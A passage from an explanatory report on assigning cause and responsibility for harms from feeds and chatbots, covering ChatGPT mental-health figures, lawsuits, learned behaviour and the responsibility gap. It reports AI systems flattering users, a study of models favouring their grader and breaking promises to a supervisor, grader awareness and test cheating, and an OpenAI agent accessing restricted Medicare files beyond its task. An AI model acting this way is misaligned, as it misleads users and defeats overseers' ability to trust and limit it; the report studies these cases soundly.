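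The three rows add up to about three million people a week, the figure The Decoder reports, but anyone who shows two of the signs is counted twice.

In a group this large, many people would have crises without any chatbot. Around four people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder at any one time, which would be 3.2 million of ChatGPT's users. Studies from many countries put new cases at about 27 per 100,000 people a year:

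800 million × 27 / 100,000 = 216,000 new cases a year, or about 4,150 a week

At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine per 100,000, some 72,000 of the same users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. Many of them would have used ChatGPT in their last days simply because they used it every week. These figures are rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health.

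OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is therefore not a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill. It is well below the number of users who would be expected to have a psychotic disorder anyway. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because many people with such a disorder will never reveal it in a chat, and making an existing illness worse is also a harm.

Suppose that ChatGPT raised the risk of psychosis by 20%. That would cause about 43,000 extra cases a year, a public health disaster. Yet the extra cases would make up only a small share of all cases among users:

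(1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

Five out of six patients would have become ill anyway, and a doctor reading one patient's log might be unable to tell whether the chatbot caused that patient's illness. The share of cases caused by the chatbot reaches half only if it doubles the risk. (The formula leaves out people whose illness the chatbot brought forward.) A product could therefore do enormous damage even if no individual patient could prove from the risk figures alone that it probably caused their illness.

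Comparing each patient's chatbot use just before a crisis with their use months earlier could help isolate the chatbot's role. But people who are becoming manic often sleep less and write more, so heavier use could be an early symptom.

Random assignment avoids this problem, and OpenAI had already assigned users to different versions of GPT-4o in the A/B tests before the April 2025 update. It could compare how often each group later showed signs of psychosis. At a baseline rate of 0.07% a week, about 620,000 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% relative increase. However, a more agreeable chatbot might also lead people who already had delusions to talk about them more. Hospital admissions would be a more reliable measure but are much rarer. If they occurred at the rate of new cases above, a four-week test would need roughly 21 million users per group. Researchers would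 also need access to medical records. Either comparison would estimate the harm of one version relative to another, not relative to having no chatbot.

### How a harm gets into an incident database

Incident databases collect cases like these so people can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, accepts news articles and other public reports from anyone. Editors check each submission and group reports about the same event. An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so an entry does not mean anyone has established the cause.

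The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software to scan news from around the world, pick out articles that seem to describe AI incidents and group them by event. The software can scan more news than volunteers can, but it can misclassify articles, and it misses events that no journalist has written about.

Researchers have added labels for intent to the AI Incident Database, but these labels don't make the distinctions needed to investigate unintended harm. A scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separated accidents from harms that were "deliberate or expected". A scheme from MIT treats a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it was unexpected. Both schemes group harms that a company foresaw and reluctantly accepted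 with harms it wanted. Facebook's boost for widely reshared posts would count as intentional harm once Zuckerberg knew its effects, even though he apparently would have removed the boost if doing so had no downside. The people applying the labels also have to work from press reports, which seldom reveal what a company expected. The OECD's definition covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, whether or not anyone intended it.

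Diffuse harms are largely missing from both collections because they have no date, no identifiable victim and no obvious headline. If, for example, the press reported one in ten deaths linked to chatbots but only one in 100,000 cases in which a chatbot left someone with a lasting false belief, a hundred deaths and a million false beliefs would produce ten entries each, and the two would look equally common in the database. If newspapers doubled their coverage of chatbots, the number of entries could double with no change in harm. The databases are more useful for finding failures that recur across products than for estimating how common those failures are.

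### TikTok and the duty to assess risks

Regulators and courts can investigate further than a database editor can, but they answer legal questions, which often differ from the question of whether a system harmed society.

| Proceeding | Question to decide | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, TikTok | Did TikTok properly assess and reduce the risks of its feed? | The Commission's provisional view, before TikTok has replied in full |
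| Los Angeles jury, Meta and YouTube | Was the companies' negligence a substantial factor in one woman's harm? | More likely than not, with clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages |
| New Mexico jury, Meta | Did Meta break consumer protection law? | More likely than not |

The European case rests on the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from their design and algorithms. These include risks to minors and to mental well-being, even when every video is lawful. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

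On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had fallen short on both assessment and mitigation (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services*). The concern is a "rabbit hole effect". If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

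Martin also reports that TikTok had identified some of these issues in its own risk assessments. If so, the company had foreseen the hazard at least in outline, so any resulting harm would be hard to call unanticipated. The Commission complains that TikTok did not analyse the risks properly or set suitable safeguards.

A breach of this duty does not prove injury, because TikTok could fail to assess a risk that later turned out to be small. The Commission does not have to show that any particular teenager became ill, or how much less distressing the feed would have been under another ranking. TikTok disputes the findings and can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and TikTok could challenge the fine in court.

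Surveys supply the prevalence figures that legal findings lack. *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the 2025 OxWell survey, about a third of pupils aged 11 to 18 in England had come across self-harm content online in the past month. About two-thirds of those pupils, or roughly 22% of all pupils, said it had appeared in their feeds or as a suggestion. Pupils with poorer mental health were more likely to report seeing it. Feeds that led pupils to more and more of this content would produce that pattern, but so would distressed pupils lingering on such posts or remembering them better. Self-harm content can also include stories of recovery, so the 22% figure measures exposure rather than harm.

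### American verdicts and settlements over addictive design

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over design, including endless scrolling. Jurors may therefore blame the product as a whole without specifying how much the ranking formula contributed.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, responsible for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Under California's usual jury instructions, a "substantial factor" in causing harm must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause.

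Meta argued that the woman had faced serious difficulties before she used social media. In a news report reprinted by the Maryland General Assembly, Google's spokesman said that YouTube was "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". Meta's argument directly addresses whether she would have been harmed without social media, while Google's is mainly about what to call the product, since a streaming service can also recommend one video after another. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

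The verdict concerns one person, so it does not conflict with research that finds small average effects. A few people can be severely harmed even when the average effect is small. People whose cases reach a jury are also not a random sample of users, since lawyers choose whom to represent and companies can settle cases they expect to lose.

The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict because all the defendants settled. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. TikTok and YouTube also settled, and Snap, the last defendant, did so on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

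New Mexico's case against Meta depended less on any individual's medical history. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden evidence that children were being sexually exploited on its services. They set a penalty of $375 million. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations, but it does not show how many children became ill. In August a court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people.

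Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland less than ten days after it began. CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026) lists a separate jury trial in Tennessee as settled on the same day, 26 August. The main agreement provides for up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Suits by individuals and school districts continue.

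The size of the settlement is poor evidence of harm. A company may pay to avoid a small chance of a ruinous verdict, and Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely or impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). If Meta had put the chance of losing that much at 1.3%, its expected loss would have been about $18 billion, more than the $17 billion settlement.

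Researchers may learn more from the changes the settlement requires. If the court approves it, most teenagers will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over it, as Barnes and colleagues tried to do around Australia's age limit. But Meta would also have to hide like counts, restrict notifications and let teenagers choose a chronological feed, so this comparison could not identify which change helped. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but Jeff Allen, now at the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

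About $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making payments of their own. Meta argues that the protections will work only if its rivals adopt them too. If teenagers who reach Meta's limit move to TikTok, their total time on social media will hardly fall. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the same argument appears in theories of structural risk, and it could be tested with usage data from all three companies.

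### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and agents that broke into other computer systems. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

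As in New Mexico, a state could win on deception without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent, which is a much stronger allegation than carelessness. OpenAI's withdrawal of its most flattering model weakens that allegation, though its decision to keep another sycophantic version supports it. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single argument than to eight independent investigations.

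Private plaintiffs have to connect the chatbot to an injury. In one case, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A California proceeding has brought together many of the earlier private suits, and the lawyers expect four of the October suits to join it.

In its response to the suit that Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His history is relevant to whether he would have died without using ChatGPT, but a bad reply may also affect someone already at risk the most. The referrals show that a safeguard worked on those occasions, but not what the chatbot wrote in between. OpenAI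 acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The full logs would show whether that happened here and whether the replies became more dangerous as his conversations went on.

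## Assigning cause and responsibility when the behaviour was learned

Full chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but nobody at the company wrote those replies. When a machine part fails, an investigator can ask the engineer who designed it what it was for and why it has that shape. A chatbot's engineers can explain what it was for but not why it behaves as it does, because they chose the data, the reward signals and the weight given to each signal, and training produced the behaviour.

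The designers' aim is therefore a poor guide to what the system does. OpenAI had told its models not to flatter users, and GPT-4o flattered them anyway. Investigators have to measure learned behaviour, and their results hold only for the users and situations they tested. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, encouraged harmful acts only with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A tester who sampled 20 user profiles at random would have had a 67% chance of missing that 2% (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

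Learned behaviour can also outlast its cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even though it never offered the personality that had first encouraged such mentions. A remedy may change the fault without removing it. Williams and colleagues' filtered model would have passed a test for false booking claims, even though it had begun to talk users out of their trips.

### When a system counts as an agent

People often say of such behaviour that a chatbot "wants" approval or that a feed "tries" to provoke. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test whether this language fits. It defines an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

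Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with a probability of 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that is after the cheese will switch sides. A mouse that keeps going right was not choosing its direction in order to get cheese.

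The answer may depend on whether the test includes the process that made the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, while the policy it produces generally is not once training has stopped.

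The test can be applied to a feed that promotes arguments because they attract comments. Suppose the company removes the comment box from those posts.

| System | What happens after the change | Agent with respect to comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker that is never retrained | It keeps using the old rule, even if newer data about each post changes some scores | No |
| Ranker retrained every day | It learns that these posts no longer get comments and promotes others that do | Yes, if the test includes the retraining |

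A chatbot is harder to classify because its weights usually stay fixed between releases, like those of the never-retrained ranker, but it can respond to what it reads. If a user asks an assistant to preserve some files and mentions that the "archive" button now deletes them, a competent assistant will avoid the button. This makes it an agent with respect to preserving the files. Showing that it is also an agent with respect to the user's approval would require a separate test that changes what earns approval.

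Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a proposed safeguard for recommenders. The safeguard rewards a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Whether this works depends on how engineers built the user model. If they trained it on past clicks, the way people's opinions respond to recommendations has already shaped its predictions, and through them the recommender's choices. The recommender may therefore still have an incentive to change users' opinions.

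*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method for leaving too much to the person who draws the causal diagram. The method needs special variables that represent how each part of the system works, but does not define which variables count, so the same situation can contain an agent in one diagram and none in another. The paper also objects that nobody can apply the algorithm in practice. The full procedure does require changing every part of a system in turn, which is unrealistic for a platform with a billion users. An investigator can still use the basic idea for a single question, such as whether a feed would stop promoting arguments if they no longer attracted comments.

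### Whether talk of aims hides the company

Saying that a feed "wants" comments can distract from the managers who decided to count them. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, their method labels those effects as decisions. Suppose managers adjust the weight on comments whenever revenue changes. A diagram that includes the weight and the revenue but omits the managers would make the weight appear to choose its own value.

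Describing a ranker as having aims helps predict its behaviour. If a platform bans one kind of provocative post, someone who treats the ranker as seeking comments will expect it, once retrained, to promote whatever else attracts them, and can check whether it does. Knowing only that managers chose to reward comments is not enough to make that prediction. Treating the ranker this way does not transfer blame to it. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent covers both a mouse and a price-setting firm, and meeting it does not make something able to answer for what it did. An investigator can reasonably use a system's aims to predict its behaviour and the company's records to establish who chose its target.

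### Three ways to test a learned cause

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected reward signal and see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI reported no such experiment for the goblins or the flattery. Each run is expensive for a large model, and one run is not enough because runs with the same settings can differ by chance.

Signals can also interact, as OpenAI thinks they did in GPT-4o. With five signals, a team needs six training runs to compare the full set with versions that each lack one signal, but 32 runs (2⁵) to try every combination. Doing each run three times brings the totals to 18 and 96. Experiments on a smaller model cost much less, but a larger model may not learn the same thing.

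A second approach looks for the training examples that contributed most to a behaviour. Influence functions, a statistical technique, estimate how much one example affected a given output without retraining the model. Leaving out a correction for how the model's parameters interact, the estimate depends on

(change in the model that favours the output) · (change in the model caused by the example)

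The dot product is large when both changes push the model's parameters in the same direction. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the technique in 2023 to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It requires access to the parameters and the training data, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also relies on approximations that suit small changes, whereas a habit such as flattery may depend on many thousands of examples that each have very little effect. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own outputs, so even a perfect trace leads back to an earlier version of the model and the signal that scored it. The technique is better at producing a list of candidate examples, which a team can test by retraining the model without them.

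Comparing model versions usually takes the least effort because the versions already exist. But two released models may differ in size, data and rewards, so any of these could explain a difference in behaviour. Checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in the same training run, make a cleaner comparison. They can show that a behaviour grew during the run, but not which reward or data caused it.

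### Do models learn to please their grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared checkpoints in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether training had taught a model to follow its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. When what the developers intend matches what the grader rewards, a model that follows its developers behaves identically to one that follows its grader, so the researchers made the two conflict.

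Researchers took early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve an instruction in the prompt or recognise it as a test.

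Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. The model could be honest, but whether it was depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

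To test whether the late checkpoint had simply become more suggestible, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint favoured the grader over users and leadership more than earlier checkpoints did. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. The researchers also tried their method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on coding tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. That comparison is closer to a retraining experiment because it adds the suspected cause and measures the result.

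These results come from coding tasks and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released as products, so they do not show that ChatGPT flatters people to please a grader. The effect may also not occur in other models. A researcher writing as vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but anyone can check the result because Olmo, unlike the o3 checkpoints, is publicly available.

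If the effect occurs in a product, it would complicate any attempt to fix harmful behaviour. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to stop flattering users. The chatbot might learn to give frank advice in general, or only in conversations that resemble the ones its grader scored. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader will score well, so training has nothing to penalise. An auditor should therefore check the remedy in ordinary conversations that look as little like tests as possible.

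Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why such a trait spreads. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reached a similar conclusion.

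As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If every round uses one type of task, a habit that suits only that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the rounds are split evenly between ten types, each specialised habit can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a general habit of working out what the grader will reward can still be reinforced in all 1,000. Developers vary training because it makes models more useful. If this variety does favour the general habit, reward-seeking could be a side effect of that choice, and developers would need to measure it during training.

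### Harm done by an action

Unlike a chatbot that harms someone by flattering them, an agent can do harm without anyone reading or believing its output. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and nothing about the task suggests that anyone wanted a break-in.

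The incident became public in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the company's slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays and worries in Canberra. The agent's learned behaviour may explain the breach, but people decided when to tell the government and how to respond.

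Cause is in some ways easier to establish here than in a case of flattery. Server records can show what the agent did, so nobody has to estimate its influence on a person's mind. The developer can also rerun the task on a copy of the portal with one thing changed. In an invented example, the agent opens restricted files in 30 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in 2 of 100 when told to use only public data. The missing instruction would then explain most of the breaches. In another rerun, the developer could make public all the figures the task requires. If the agent then stopped opening restricted files, it had presumably been opening them to finish its research. The main weakness of such reruns is that an agent may recognise the copy as a test and behave better than it would on a real site.

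### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even when investigators know what caused a learned behaviour, they may disagree about who should answer for it. The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 article by the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. He then argues in five steps:

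1. As programming moves from written rules to learning systems, programmers lose control over the finished product and can no longer check it for errors.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour.
3. Machines that must adapt to new situations have to learn while in use, so they will make mistakes while in use.
4. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine is too fast or knows more than its operator, or too expensive.
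5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what learning machines do, and that morality and law must find a way to address the resulting gap in responsibility. In one of his examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* attributes the same view to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, and gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone.

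The premises fit today's products unevenly. The third fits a feed that a company retrains constantly, but a chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases can be tested extensively before each release. The fourth fits only partly, because a company can't read every conversation but can sample them and withdraw a model within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The fifth is the least convincing. It may hold for traffic control or medical diagnosis, which Matthias had in mind, but people can manage without a feed that maximises comments, so a company that could have offered a simpler product chose the risk.

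### Replies to the gap

**Foreseeability.** A maker who cannot predict a particular failure may still be able to predict that failures of that kind will occur. Matthias considers this and replies that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing within 1% of their best, does not guarantee that a given lift won't fail. Although that is true of one lift, a manufacturer of 10,000 such lifts can expect about 300 to fall outside that range, and can decide in advance whether to sell them, warn the buyers or add an override. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings.

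The reply is stronger for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because even rare failures occur in predictable numbers. It is weaker for a new kind of behaviour, because a failure rate doesn't cover failures that nobody has thought to count. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) treats unforeseen harms as the central difficulty.

**Negligence.** The law of negligence asks whether someone took reasonable care, which does not require control over the final act. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

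cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a test for flattery would cost $300,000 and reduce the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. The test would reduce the expected harm by $1 million, so skipping it would be careless even if nobody could predict which user would be hurt. This calculation assumes that the company can estimate the probabilities, which is hardest for behaviour that nobody has measured. The injured person would also have to prove that the test would have prevented the injury.

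**Product liability.** Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes its ability to keep learning relevant to whether it is defective. Strict liability avoids most of Matthias's argument because it does not depend on control or blame. But courts must still decide what counts as a defect in a system that is expected to make some mistakes. Countries can let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge then available. The directive compensates people for injuries and certain losses, so it offers little help with a societal harm that has no identifiable victim.

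*AI and Moral Responsibility* uses the history of lifts to argue that the law can adapt. When lifts stopped needing human operators about a century ago, liability moved to manufacturers for faulty design, building owners for poor maintenance and passengers for misuse. The author knows of nobody who complained of a responsibility gap. This shows that automation alone does not create one, but the example is less persuasive about systems that learn, because those lifts, unlike Matthias's, followed fixed instructions.

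**Many hands.** Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people each had some control. One team may have collected users' ratings, another chosen the weights, a third run the tests and a manager approved the launch. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes it harder to identify who is responsible. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's problem, because there are too many candidates instead of none. Companies can reduce it by naming in advance who may stop a launch and recording what that person knew, but these steps do not solve the problem of behaviour that no one could have predicted.

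Matthias did not mean his argument to excuse large companies, and nearly twenty years later he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple. The replies to his argument narrow the gap considerably for feeds and chatbots. It remains when a company chose sensible targets, tested carefully, watched for trouble and still caused a new kind of harm. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. An industry fund could do the same for such harms, so that victims would not have to wait for someone to prove fault.

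### What a developer can still call unforeseen

Each published warning makes it harder for developers to claim that they could not have foreseen a harm. Before 2024, a developer might have said that nobody had shown a chatbot learning to single out susceptible users. Williams and colleagues then showed this in an experiment, so a developer who still says so is at best unaware of the research. When OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update, its competitors also had notice that user ratings can encourage flattery and that ordinary launch tests can miss it.

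Developers are now warning about graders in their own documents too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. They also cite the evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

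Someone has probably predicted almost every possible harm from AI, so after an accident it is easy to find a paper that turned out to be right. It would be fairer to say that a warning made a harm foreseeable only if it described a mechanism that the product shares and suggested a test that the developer could feasibly run. Williams and colleagues' work meets that standard for a chatbot trained on users' ratings, because a developer can vary the user's apparent history and compare the replies. The evidence on reward-seeking is newer, and the attempt to reproduce it on Olmo failed. A developer need not assume that its own model seeks reward, but it has good reason to check if it trains the model in a similar way.

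Developers can still be surprised by which users get hurt, how two reward signals interact, or how far a habit spreads to later versions. But they can no longer plausibly claim that they didn't expect a model trained on approval to flatter users. Since the Medicare incident, the same is true of an agent exceeding its permissions to finish a harmless task.

Judging developers only by what they knew would reward those who avoided finding out. A company that studied its model and published the risks would have created evidence against itself, while a competitor that ran no tests could claim it didn't know. Asking what a careful developer should have known removes that advantage. Under this standard, an investigator should request records of the warnings that reached the company and of the tests it considered but decided not to run.
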